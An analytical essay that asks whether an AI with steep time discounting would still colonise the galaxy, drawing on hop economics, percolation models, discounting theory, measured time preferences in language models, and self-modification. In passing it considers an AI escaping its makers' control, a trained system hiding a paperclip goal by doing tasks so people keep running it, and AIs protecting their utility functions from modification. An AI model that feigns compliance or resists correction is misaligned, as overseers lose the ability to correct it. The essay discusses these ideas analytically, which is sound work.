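It might seem that the prospect of an endless chain would justify a first hop that doesn't pay by itself. It does not, if the hops are alike. When every agent launches, V = (H − C)/(1 − e^(−ρT)), and putting this back into the launch condition gives e^(−ρT)·H > C again. A chain of equal hops therefore has the same break-even rate as one hop. (A poor star on the way to a rich cluster is an exception, because the hops are then unequal.)

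With a 60-year lag and a discount rate of 3% a year, the founder values the next star at about 17% of its own, the one after that at about 3%, and the tenth at about 15 parts in a billion. The endless chain of later stars adds only about 20% to the value of the founder's star, or a quarter of one percent if the rate is 10% a year. The founder therefore barely cares whether the wave continues. It continues anyway because, at the 3% rate, the copy at the tenth star gives the eleventh a weight of 17%, as the founder did for the first star after its own.

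The chain above has one launch per colony, and a real front would need only slightly more. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) models expansion in which ships leave from the newest colonies and finds that 1.1 to 1.2 ships per colony keep the front moving at a constant speed. Its author considered two centuries ample time for a colony to prepare these ships.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) contains the closest published argument to this one. It also calculates the value of landing at one star from the value of landing at the next, multiplying that value by the expected number of probes that survive the trip and find an empty star. Hanson found that colonists would show "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the moving wave. That patience comes from selection among independent colonies with varied values, whereas the hop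 argument works with agents that all stay as impatient as the founder.

Hanson's model implies that colonists delay launching probes until growth at their own star begins to slow. An impatient AI would do much the same, since using its energy at home brings higher returns early on. This delay slows the wave of expansion but does not make a launch less attractive, because the wait for returns starts only when the probe leaves.

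### What the hop argument takes for granted

For the wave to continue, each copy must want what its founder wanted, and the founder's reason for launching must apply to the copy too. An AI that sends a probe as insurance against disaster at home may be satisfied with two or three stars, and its copies may feel safe enough to stop there. An AI that wants more computation, or more of some object to exist, would still have a reason to expand after that.

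The copy should also count delays from its own present, unless it discounts exponentially, in which case the starting date doesn't affect its decision. Counting from the founder's launch date instead reduces the value of the resources used and of the return by the same factor, which is also why exponential discounters keep to their plans. The starting date does matter for an AI with a deadline, such as one that cares only about the next thousand years. If every copy starts a fresh thousand years on arrival, the wave continues. If they all inherit the founder's end date, the wave stops within a thousand years, and at a tenth of light speed it cannot have gone further than 100 light years.

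If the AI's goal is tied to the home star, the long delay in sending anything home does not by itself stop the wave. A colony 1,000 light years out can send nothing home in less than 1,000 years, but the same delay applies to what it gives up by launching further. The energy for the launch could have gone into research results for the home star, which would also have taken 1,000 years to arrive. Results from a star ten light years further out take at most ten years longer, so the 1,000 years cancels out of the comparison and only the short extra delay counts. A home-tied goal stops the wave once nothing more would be useful at the home star, or immediately if no colony can serve the goal at all.

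The founder could still forbid its copies to replicate. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, recount an argument by Carl Sagan and William Newman that self-replicating probes would be so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them. An impatient AI has an extra reason to accept a ban, since it would give up so little. Discounted at 10% a year, the later stars are worth a quarter of a percent of what it already has, so even a slight worry that well-armed descendants might attack it could be enough to justify a ban. But it discounts that danger too, so a threat from the hundredth generation of colonies counts for no more than their benefits do.

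An AI that launched every probe itself would still expand some distance. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a launch would be worthwhile for stars up to about 115 light years away, a range that includes roughly 15,000 stars. At 30% a year, the limit would be about ten light years, and the AI would hold about ten stars. These figures use Shulman's ratio and assume that probes travel at a tenth of light speed, building takes six years, and a signal must travel home.

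A partial ban would achieve little. Ivliev estimates that if each successful probe makes only two or three more, there will be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. To halt the wave, the founder has to keep the average number of successful copies per colony below one, and a single colony that escapes the rule can restart the wave.

### How far apart the stars can be

Each hop also has to be short enough to be worth making. When a front reaches a wide gap, the lag is longer than it was for the founder, and crossing may not be worthwhile. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues studied how gaps affect a front, but they deliberately avoided assumptions about motives, so their model includes no economics. In the model, each settled star, like the original one, sends a probe to whichever unsettled star it can reach soonest. Probes have a fixed speed and a maximum range,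 and a star needs some time between launches. Only a fraction f of stars are suitable.

If there are plenty of targets, the front of the expansion moves at roughly d/(d/v + L), where d is the length of a hop, v is the probe's speed and L is the time before a new colony can launch its own probes. With ten-light-year hops, probes travelling at 10% of light speed and a century between arrival and launch, the front moves at 5% of light speed and crosses the galaxy in about two million years. If the probes travel at 1% of light speed, the century between arrival and launch adds only a tenth to the crossing time.

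Whether the expansion has enough targets depends on η = f·n·d³, where n is the density of stars and d is now the maximum range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues scattered up to 10,000 points at random in a box and counted how many could be reached from a single origin by successive hops. When η is about 0.17, a typical star has one neighbour in range and the front soon runs out of targets. Once η passes about 0.88, nearly all the suitable stars belong to one connected network. Near the Sun, where n is about 0.0023 per cubic light year, reaching that threshold requires a range of 7.3 light years if every star is suitable (f = 1).

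Discounting limits the range of a hop in this model, because an AI won't attempt a hop whose lag is too long, however well its probes are built. The table gives the highest discount rate at which the network stays connected. It combines the threshold of 0.88 with the break-even condition, assuming a return-to-cost ratio of 10^15, six years of building and a signal back to the star that launched the probe.

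| Share of stars that are suitable | Range needed (light years) | Highest rate at 10% of light speed | Highest rate at 1% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.3 | 0.41 | 0.051 |
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 100 | 34 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 0.047 | 0.0054 |

The top row probably applies to an AI. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) distinguishes between a biological species that gradually settles inviting worlds and the "indifferent, machine-like expansion" of self-replicating probes. A machine that needs only starlight and ordinary rock can use most stars. If its probes are reasonably fast, only a discount rate above about 41% a year breaks up the network, not far below the 58% that would have prevented the first trip to Proxima. If the probes are slow or need rare kinds of star, a rate of a few percent would be enough to break it up.

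### Waiting for the stars to move

Even then the front keeps moving. Stars near the Sun drift relative to one another at about 30 kilometres a second, so a colony with no target in range today will eventually have one. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated 10,000 moving stars at a time and found that when suitable stars are too sparse for probes to hop between them, the fastest-moving settled stars carry the front along at roughly 100 kilometres a second. The front then crosses the galaxy in about 300 million years, whatever the speed or range of the probes. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) applies the same idea to a civilisation that waits for other stars to pass close by. Such a civilisation could settle every system around a red dwarf, the smallest and most common type of star, in two billion years without ever travelling more than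 ten light years.

An impatient AI can still take part in such a slow expansion because waiting for a star to approach requires no investment. It keeps using its own star in the meantime and launches once doing so becomes worthwhile.

For an AI with a discount rate of 1, a benefit loses 63% of its value with each year of delay. Under the table's assumptions for the faster probes, a launch is worthwhile if the target is within about 2.6 light years. No star is that close to the Sun now, but at the stellar density and speeds Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, one comes within that distance about every 200,000 years.

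They also calculated how rare such encounters must be before the galaxy is too young to have filled up. Settling 100 billion stars from one origin takes only about 36 doublings, so each colony could wait 270 million years between launches and the expansion would still finish within ten billion years. If all stars are suitable, a range of 0.071 light years is enough. An AI would refuse a hop that short only if its discount rate were above about 4.9 a year, which halves the value of a benefit for every 52 days of delay. For such a hop, nearly all of the lag is the six years of building at the destination. The fast mind in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, with its rate of 6.93, exceeds this limit and would never launch.

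All of this requires colonies to last long enough for a star to come within range. In the steady-state version of the model, the share of suitable stars that are settled at any time is 1 − L/S, where L is now the average time between launches, including any wait for a target, and S is the average time for which a colony remains able to launch. If S is shorter than L, settlements die out faster than they spread. Some simulated colonies survived by chance even when the average lifetime was 125,000 years and encounters were about 318,000 years apart. They were in groups of unusually close stars, where colonists kept resettling one another's systems, and large empty regions surrounded these groups.

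Steep discounting could stop a wave of expansion even if every launch were worthwhile, because an AI might neglect slow dangers that a more patient one would remove. An AI with a discount rate of 1 per year would give up practically nothing today to prevent its own destruction in a thousand years, since it would weight that loss by e^(−1,000). If such neglect usually ended its colonies within 200,000 years, most of them would be gone before the next star came into range.

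## Where a steep discount rate could come from

If a probe to Proxima takes 60 years to pay off, only an AI that discounts at more than about 58% a year would decline to send it. The AI would need a rate above 490% a year to refuse even the very short trips that eventually become possible as stars drift closer together. Investors usually use rates of a few percent, so something would have to make an AI far more impatient than they are. The cause would also have to last, because an AI that becomes patient after a thousand years can launch then.

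### Fast thinking

Clemmensen suggested that a steep discount rate could come from speed of thought. jacob_cannell developed a similar idea in the LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles. Electronic hardware with a brain-like design might therefore think a million times as fast as a person and experience a year every thirty seconds. To such a mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of a jetliner. jacob_cannell concluded that civilisations grow inwards, towards smaller and faster computers, because every gain in speed proportionally raises the opportunity cost of expansion.

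If this mind discounts at 3% for each year it experiences, its discount rate per calendar year is 30,000, and a benefit loses half its weight with every 12 minutes of delay. At the same 3% per subjective year, a much smaller speedup of roughly 20 times human speed is enough to rule out the 60-year trip, and roughly 165 times is enough to rule out the shortest hops.

But a rate of 30,000 also rules out nearly everything the AI might do at home. A benefit due tomorrow would have a weight of about 2 × 10^−36, so the AI wouldn't wait a day for a new chip, let alone five years for the first batch of material from Mercury. Such an AI probably couldn't take over a star system. One reader of the post argued that the AI's makers would also have little use for it if it had no patience for anything slow relative to its own thinking.

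The steep rate also depends on the AI discounting by the time it experiences rather than by calendar time. Another reader doubted that it would, and expected a machine's discount rate to depend more on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can forecast. jacob_cannell tended to agree. A third reader argued that a mind that thinks a million times faster also experiences a lifetime a million times longer, which should offset the impatience.

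Even an AI that discounts by the time it experiences can avoid the wait, as Shulman noted, by switching itself off until the colony reports. If it stayed on, it would experience the 60 years as 60 million. While switched off it experiences almost no time, so the return keeps nearly all of its value. It also loses very little at home, because its computers will still be there when it restarts and the Sun will have used up only 60 of its remaining billions of years. Such an AI should therefore switch itself off while it waits for any worthwhile return, and would act almost as patiently as one that doesn't discount at all.

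If the AI instead discounts by calendar time, pausing doesn't help, but its speed of thought doesn't make it impatient either. Fast thinking discourages an AI from expanding only if it discounts by subjective time and can't or won't pause. It might consider pausing too dangerous, because a paused AI can't respond to a fault or a rival, and if several AIs share a star system, those still running might take what the paused ones own. But it could leave automatic guards running, or slow its thinking to human speed, at which 3% per subjective year is again 3% per calendar year.

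### Better uses at home

jacob_cannell said in the comments that the case against expansion was economic and had little to do with patience. A starship might double a civilisation's size after hundreds or thousands of years, whereas better chips could double it much sooner and with a tiny fraction of the resources.

The general rule in *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) is that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than its discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. While the home economy is growing, its growth therefore counts towards the break-even rate. A home economy that doubles every 14 months would match the 58% threshold even for an AI with no impatience.

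To do so for the full 60 years, however, the economy would have to double about 50 times. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, which is about 44 doublings short of the Sun's total output. At 3% growth a year, those 44 doublings would take about a thousand years. If machines tripled their numbers every six months, as in Ellery's plan for the Moon, the same doublings would take 14 years. After that, the AI could get more energy only from other stars.

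Better computers could keep raising the value of each joule for some time. But one reader pointed out that only so much data fits into a small space, and jacob_cannell accepted that space travel could make sense once this kind of growth had ended completely. Even while the growth lasts, better chips are a weak reason to stay at home, because the AI can send each new design to Proxima by radio in just over four years and raise the value of energy there too.

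Even an AI that is still growing fast may do better to launch at once. Shulman's probe needs only about three days of humanity's present energy use. If an AI starts with that much power and puts all of it into growth, diverting three days' worth to a probe delays its later growth by about three days. In return, it gets the output of a second Sun-like star 14 years sooner than if it had grown for 14 years before launching. At a discount rate of 3%, getting that output sooner is worth about 330 times as much as avoiding the three-day delay. This assumes the AI already knows how to build the probe, so the stronger reason to wait is that better probes are still to come.

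### When to launch

A faster ship that leaves later may overtake one that leaves early. A civilisation may therefore keep putting off its departure for as long as it expects faster ships, which Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls an incentive trap. His "wait calculation" finds the departure date that gives the earliest arrival. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the trip will then take 145 years.

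The calculation balances a year of waiting against the time it saves on the journey. Let T₀ be the length of the trip today, and let speed grow at a rate r. A ship that leaves after w years arrives after

w + T₀·e^(−rw) years.

The total of waiting and travel time is smallest when one more year of waiting shortens the trip by exactly one year. This happens when the trip takes 1/r years, where r is the annual growth rate of speed. If energy grows at 1.4% a year and speed grows as the square root of energy, r is about 0.7% and the best trip length is about 143 years, close to Kennedy's figure. On the same assumptions, a ship that left today would need about 12,000 years.

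How steeply an agent discounts the future barely affects its best launch date. If launching costs little and the reward comes on arrival, every agent that discounts at all prefers the launch date that gives the earliest arrival. Each year of waiting past that date makes the arrival later. Centauri Dreams quotes Kennedy's view that it would be wrong to delay any longer in the hope of a breakthrough.

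The speed of light sets a firmer limit. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, redid the calculation with this limit and applied it to light sails that would reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) reports that he found a speed beyond which waiting for faster ships no longer brings an earlier arrival. Alpha Centauri is about 4.4 light years away, so a later craft could shorten the 20-year trip by at most about 16 years, and waiting longer than that to launch would mean arriving later.

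Growth at home and better ships can therefore delay a launch by decades, or by around a thousand years at human rates of growth. Either delay is very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

### The danger of losing the return

An AI with no impatience might still ignore distant payoffs because it doesn't expect to survive to collect them. This alone would stop a 60-year project only if the AI's yearly hazard rate were about 58%, meaning it expected to last only about 21 months. An AI still under its makers' control could reasonably expect that, since they may shut it down or replace it. But by the time it controls a star system, it has escaped that danger. Its remaining risks, such as rivals and its own mistakes, would have to be just as severe to stop it from expanding.

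Danger at home can also be a reason to launch, since a probe can serve as insurance. For example, a rival can seize stored energy but not a probe that left years ago. The danger is a reason to discount a colony's returns mainly for an AI that must survive at home to benefit from them.

Such an AI would also have to be extremely sure of the danger. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest possible rate determines how much the far future counts. Suppose there is an even chance that the yearly risk is 3% and that it is 0.01%. Averaging the two weights for each delay gives:

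| Delay (years) | Weight if the risk is 3% | Weight if the risk is 0.01% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.999 | 0.870 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 0.165 | 0.994 | 0.580 | 0.91% |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^−14 | 0.905 | 0.452 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^−131 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.017% |

After 1,000 years, the dangerous future adds almost nothing to the average weight. The safe future, which has a 50% chance of being the real one, still has a weight of about 0.9. The average is therefore about 0.45, which is what a constant rate of about 0.08% a year would give. Averaging the two rates first would give 1.5% a year and a weight of only 3 × 10^−7.

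The same reasoning applies to much worse odds. Suppose an AI discounts at 3% for other reasons and sees only a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future in which it survives to collect any return. If that future is otherwise safe, a probe to Proxima is still worth about 5,500 times its cost, using Shulman's ratio of return to cost.

Tannira and Bettencourt extend the calculation to a range of possible hazards. If the hazard follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100% a year, the average weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting. A benefit 60 years away then keeps 1/61 of its value. If the AI knew for certain that the hazard was 100% a year, the benefit would keep only about 9 × 10^−27 of its value.

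Economists have disputed Weitzman's result. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging a project's future value instead of its present value makes the effective rate rise over time to the highest possible rate. Most participants in the debate that followed accept something close to Weitzman's conclusion, though for different reasons. The dispute matters less for hazards than for interest rates, because an AI's overall chance of surviving is its average chance across the futures it considers possible. But Weitzman's result doesn't help an AI that knows its own pure time preference is steep.

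### Poor foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that an agent with no time preference can look impatient because it can't see far ahead. The agent estimates the value of a future event by imagining it, and the estimate contains random error whose variance grows in proportion to the delay. It also has a general idea of what such events are usually worth, called a prior. The less reliable the estimate, the more the agent relies on the prior. If the prior averages zero, its forecast is on average the true value multiplied by

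D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance of the error for an event one year away, divided by the variance of the true values. This has the same form as hyperbolic discounting. With α at 0.1 a year, the agent treats a benefit 60 years away as if it were worth a seventh of its true value.

Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly discounted at all in a computer foraging task with the same timing. Their model explains the difference on the assumption that the monkeys could foresee the results of foraging much better. It also predicts that this kind of discounting shrinks with intelligence, experience and time to think, and disappears with full information.

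A superintelligence should have more of all of these than a person, and its foresight would have to be very bad for this effect to stop it from expanding. For even one year's output from a star, received after 60 years, to be worth no more than the launch, α would have to be about 2 × 10^13 a year. An agent with errors that large could hardly predict anything one second ahead. A superintelligence might still distrust a forecast of such a huge return, perhaps because it doubts that the colony could be built or would stay loyal. But a report from the first colony would remove much of that doubt.

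Uncertainty is also a reason to experiment. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a choice between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that pays either 1 or nothing every time, where a single try reveals which. If ψ is the chance that the risky option is good and γ is the weight of the next step's payoff relative to this one's, the agent should try it whenever the safe payoff is below

ψ/(1 − γ + γψ).

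With ψ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.53, so the agent should explore even if the safe option's average payoff is five times as high. If each step takes 60 years and the agent discounts at 3% a year, γ falls to 0.165 and the limit to 0.12. Impatience therefore reduces the value of the information from a test probe, but that information still makes the probe worth slightly more than its average payoff.

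### What training leaves behind

Training might directly produce an impatient AI. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. A discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Training often runs in episodes too, and rewards after an episode ends don't count.

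Tannira and Bettencourt describe agents trained in this way as impatient by design, but they note that engineers choose γ mostly for computational convenience. γ is a training setting that affects which behaviour training strengthens, and the finished system need not have a goal with the same discount factor. Suppose every training task takes an hour. A system that cares only about its reward in the current hour may do well, but so may one that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips and does the tasks so that people keep running it. If no task involves a choice about the next 60 years, both may earn the same rewards. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a trained system's own time preference matches its γ.

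Even if a system adopted γ as its own preference, the yearly rate would depend on how long a step takes. With γ = 0.99, the rate is about 1% a year for one-year steps, 367% for one-day steps, and more than 30 million percent for one-second steps. A system that counts only the steps it runs could also pause between them, like the fast mind that discounts by its own clock.

An AI that cares only about the current episode would be a stronger case, since it gives later benefits no weight. It would never send a probe unless it could extend the episode until the return arrived. But if the episode were short, it would also have no reason to spend decades surrounding its star with collectors, so it is unlikely to control a whole star system.

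### Measurements in language models

Researchers have measured the time preferences of language models, usually by offering them a choice between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers repeated every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half the trials, and found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

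These rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models tended to choose more consistently. In a separate test on six of the models, varying the user's name across 36 alternatives had little effect. Taken at face value, all 16 rates are far too low to rule out the 60-year probe, though most would rule out a thousand-year trip.

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models 14 financial questions, 100 times each, and compared the answers with survey data from 53 countries. Two of the questions asked what payment in one year and in ten years would be as good as $100 now. The models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten. The study found the models more patient than people in almost every country.

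They also report that several models had a yearly discount factor above 1, which would mean valuing later money more than earlier money, but their published answers don't support this. They calculate the factor as the ninth root of the ratio of the one-year payment to the ten-year payment. The most extreme combinations of answers give factors of 0.88 and 0.97, or discount rates of about 3% to 13% a year, close to the range that Fish and colleagues found.

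Other studies looked at how discounting changes with delay. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among models with consistent discount curves, the hyperbola fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

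The shape of the discount curve matters when comparing these results with the break-even rates. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire used to estimate k in the weight 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At k = 0.005, the discount rate starts at about 180% a year but falls as the delay grows, so a benefit 60 years away keeps about 0.9% of its value, the same as at a constant 7.8% a year. If the curve held over that delay, the probe would easily be worth sending, even though the initial rate looks steep enough to rule it out.

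Smaller models often gave less orderly answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a model with four billion parameters $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the six-month option would pay out before the deadline, but the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only the leading commercial ones chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that for most of the models tested, the chance of choosing the later payment did not change in an orderly way with the delay and the extra money.

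These results don't show how a superintelligence would value a star. The questions concern modest sums over at most ten years, and in the study by Fish and colleagues the money belongs to someone else. Money also earns interest, so even an AI with no time preference could reasonably advise a user to take $100 now over $103 next year. The measured rates may so reflect what the models have learned about saving and investment. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates apply in other settings.

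The preferences are also easy to change. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models built for step-by-step reasoning chose later rewards when the prompt told them to focus on the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the small model's preferences without retraining it. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity at one layer while it was running, which more than tripled the odds that it favoured a long-term option over a short-term one.

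## Whether an AI would edit its own discounting away

An AI that understood its own code could make itself permanently more patient, much as Rios-Sialer and colleagues temporarily made a small model more patient. If impatient AIs usually changed themselves this way, steep discounting would only delay their expansion.

Some people expect an AI to edit its own discounting away. In the comments on *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a post about controlling AIs that discount, one reader said that self-modifying rational agents "will correct their discounting pretty rapidly" where it gets in the way of their goals. As evidence, the reader said that a little education leads most investors to lengthen their time horizons ten to a hundredfold.

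An investor who learns about compound interest finds a better way to get something they already wanted. An AI with a pure time preference is in a different position, because discounting is part of what it wants and so doesn't get in the way of its goals. Whether such an AI has any reason to edit itself depends much more on the shape of its discount function than on its steepness.

### Plans that later selves overturn

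Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this reversal to introduce the problem of agents that don't stick to their plans.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce the reversal. Suppose the weight on a sum due in t days is 1/(1 + 0.2t). Thirty days before the first payment, the $100 is worth 100/7, or about $14.30, and the $110 due a day later is worth 110/7.2, or about $15.30. When the first payment falls due, the $100 is worth its full value and the $110 is worth about $91.70. An exponential discounter never switches, because an extra day of delay reduces the value of the later sum by the same factor whether that day is tomorrow or a month away.

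An agent is time-consistent if its later selves still want to carry out the plan it made earlier. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that among agents whose weights depend only on the delay, the exponential discounters are the only time-consistent ones. Lattimore and Hutter extended this to agents whose discount functions change as they age. Let w_k(t) be the weight that an agent gives, at time k, to a reward at time t. The agent's plans stay consistent in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

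w_k(t) = α_k·w_1(t) for every t from k onwards.

Each later set of weights must be a rescaled copy of the first. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every plan's score by that number, so the best plan stays the best. If the later weights are not a rescaled copy, the agent would make some choices differently. For example, if an agent at first gives one date three times the weight of a later date, and afterwards only twice the weight, it would at first prefer 1 unit at the earlier date to 2.5 at the later one, and then prefer the 2.5.

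Strotz's result follows from this condition. When weights depend only on the delay, each passing year shifts the whole curve by a year. The shifted curve is a rescaled copy of the original only if every year of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor.

However, the condition doesn't require a constant rate. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that inconsistency comes from basing the discount rate on the delay from the present instead of the calendar date, not from the shape of the curve. A parent planning for a child could discount at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% a year from then until 2025, and would still agree with the plan in 2014. The parent would become inconsistent by always applying the 10% rate to the next seven years, whatever the current date. Rasmusen adds that a person can discount very steeply and still be consistent.

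Inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with nothing. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent that looks only two steps ahead can take a reward or wait for a slightly larger one. The reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. The agent decides to wait one step and take the 2/3, but a step later it can see the 3/4 and decides to wait again. It waits forever and never collects, whereas an exponential discounter eventually stops and takes the reward. An AI that expected a slightly faster ship every year could put off its first launch in the same way for as long as the ships kept improving.

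An agent loses little if its discounting is only slightly inconsistent over time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, judged by the weights the agent starts with, is at most a sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times, plus an arbitrarily small error term. An AI whose discount function is almost exponential would therefore have little to gain by correcting it.

### Judging an edit by present goals

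The main argument against expecting an AI to edit away its impatience is that it would judge the edit by its current goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions (the rules by which they score outcomes) from modification. An AI that wants paperclips can predict that if it stopped wanting them, there would be fewer paperclips. Similarly, an AI that cares almost entirely about the next five years can predict that a patient successor would spend those years saving for later, which is a loss by the AI's current goals.

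Hibbard (2012) turned the argument into a proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent chooses an action together with the decision rule it will use next. For a new rule to score higher than the old one, it would at some point have to make a choice that scores higher than the old rule's choice in the same situation. This is impossible because the old rule already picks the highest-scoring option in every situation. Hibbard concluded that the agent will not choose to modify its utility function "or temporal discount".

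The proof assumes that the agent edits itself only for a strict gain, that nothing in its environment can read or change its program, and that it discounts at a constant rate. The last assumption matters most here because it means the agent's later selves agree with it about how to weigh future dates, which is not true of a hyperbolic discounter.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Their theorem covers an agent that meets four conditions:

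- It foresees how an edit will change its own later actions.
- It scores those later actions with its current utility function.
- It starts out choosing perfectly by that standard.
- Its utility function and its beliefs about the world don't depend on the edits themselves.

However such an agent edits itself, its later versions will score as well on the original utility function as the original agent would have in the same situations. It might rewrite its code to run faster, for example, but it won't give up its goals.

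Everitt and colleagues describe agents that break the first two conditions. An "ignorant" agent overlooks how an edit would affect its later actions, so it is indifferent to such edits and may damage itself by accident. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. In their example, a chess program discovers that it can change its utility function so that every position counts as a win. A hedonistic program makes the change, but one that meets the four conditions does not, because it would then play worse chess.

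In this model the agent can change its policy (its full set of rules for acting) or its utility function, but the discount factor γ is fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover an edit to γ. The model does allow the agent to adopt the complete behaviour of a more patient agent, but an AI that meets the theorem's conditions would do so only if that behaviour scored just as well at its own γ.

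A hedonistic agent that could edit its discount factor γ would probably raise it. If its utility is at most 1 per step, its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10,000 when γ is 0.9999. But this agent would also have set its utility to the maximum in every situation, so being more patient would not make it want to expand to other stars. At most, it might want to protect itself for a very long time, which could include sending a few probes as insurance.

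Omohundro also mentions exceptional cases in which a system does want to change its utility function, such as when others can read its code. A system that others could blackmail might give itself an overwhelming aversion to giving in, so that nobody tries. It might similarly make itself more patient, if patience won it better terms in negotiations. An AI alone in its star system would not have this reason to become more patient, because it has nobody to negotiate with.

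### What each kind of agent would lock in

An agent that discounts inconsistently has to change how its later selves discount in order to protect its present goals. Otherwise, they will use different weights and overturn its plans.

Suppose an agent now gives weight D(t) to a benefit t years away. Ideally, it wants its self s years from now to weigh each date as it does today. That later self should therefore multiply a benefit at date t by D(t)/D(s), where dividing by D(s) only rescales the weights. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, an agent edited this way is consistent from then on, so it has no further reason to edit its discounting.

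Under exponential discounting, D(t)/D(s) = e^(−ρt)/e^(−ρs) = e^(−ρ(t−s)), which is the rule the later self would have used anyway, so the edit changes nothing. An AI with a discount rate of 1 a year refuses a 60-year project today, and it is content for its later self to refuse one a million years from now.

One exception is an exponential discounter whose weights also extend into the past, so that it gives earlier dates more weight than the present. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* considers an agent with a 10% rate that assigns a 0.1% chance to time travel being possible. After about 70 years, its best course is to search for a way back. Yudkowsky (2008) reports in *Against discount rates* that Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about an AI with a 5% rate. Such an AI might expand despite a very steep rate, because whatever it eventually sent back would arrive early and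 the wait for a star's resources would not matter. One reader objected that the value of searching depends on how much an extra hour of research raises the chance of success, which could be almost nothing. The incentive to search also disappears if the AI's weights cover only the future, or if it is certain that physics rules out time travel.

**Hyperbolic discounting.** abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, suggested that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its curve to one point in time. Its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life. If the weights are 1/(1 + κt) and t counts from the edit, the yearly rate at date t is κ/(1 + κt). With κ = 0.1, the edited AI would weigh later benefits as follows:

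| Years since the edit | Yearly discount rate | Weight on a benefit 60 years away | 1,000 years away | 1 million years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.0099 | 1.0 × 10^−5 |
| 100 | 0.91% | 0.65 | 0.099 | 1.1 × 10^−4 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

At a constant discount rate of 10% a year and Shulman's ratio of return to cost, a probe is worth sending only if its returns arrive within about 370 years. At a constant 0.1%, the limit is about 41,000 years. The edited AI's rate keeps falling after that, so a probe to any star in the galaxy eventually becomes worth sending.

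The initial steepness makes almost no difference, because the yearly rate is close to 1/t once κt is much larger than 1. A thousand years after the edit, an AI that began with a rate of 1,000% a year would also be discounting at about 0.1% a year.

A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.1 would send probes even without an edit. It gives a benefit a million years away a weight of about one in 100,000, but a star that returns 10^15 times the launch cost every year easily makes up for that. Editing makes a difference for less profitable projects, such as one that returns twice its cost in a single payment after 60 years. The unedited AI gives that payment a weight of one seventh and turns the project down every year. The edited AI starts to accept such projects 50 years after the edit.

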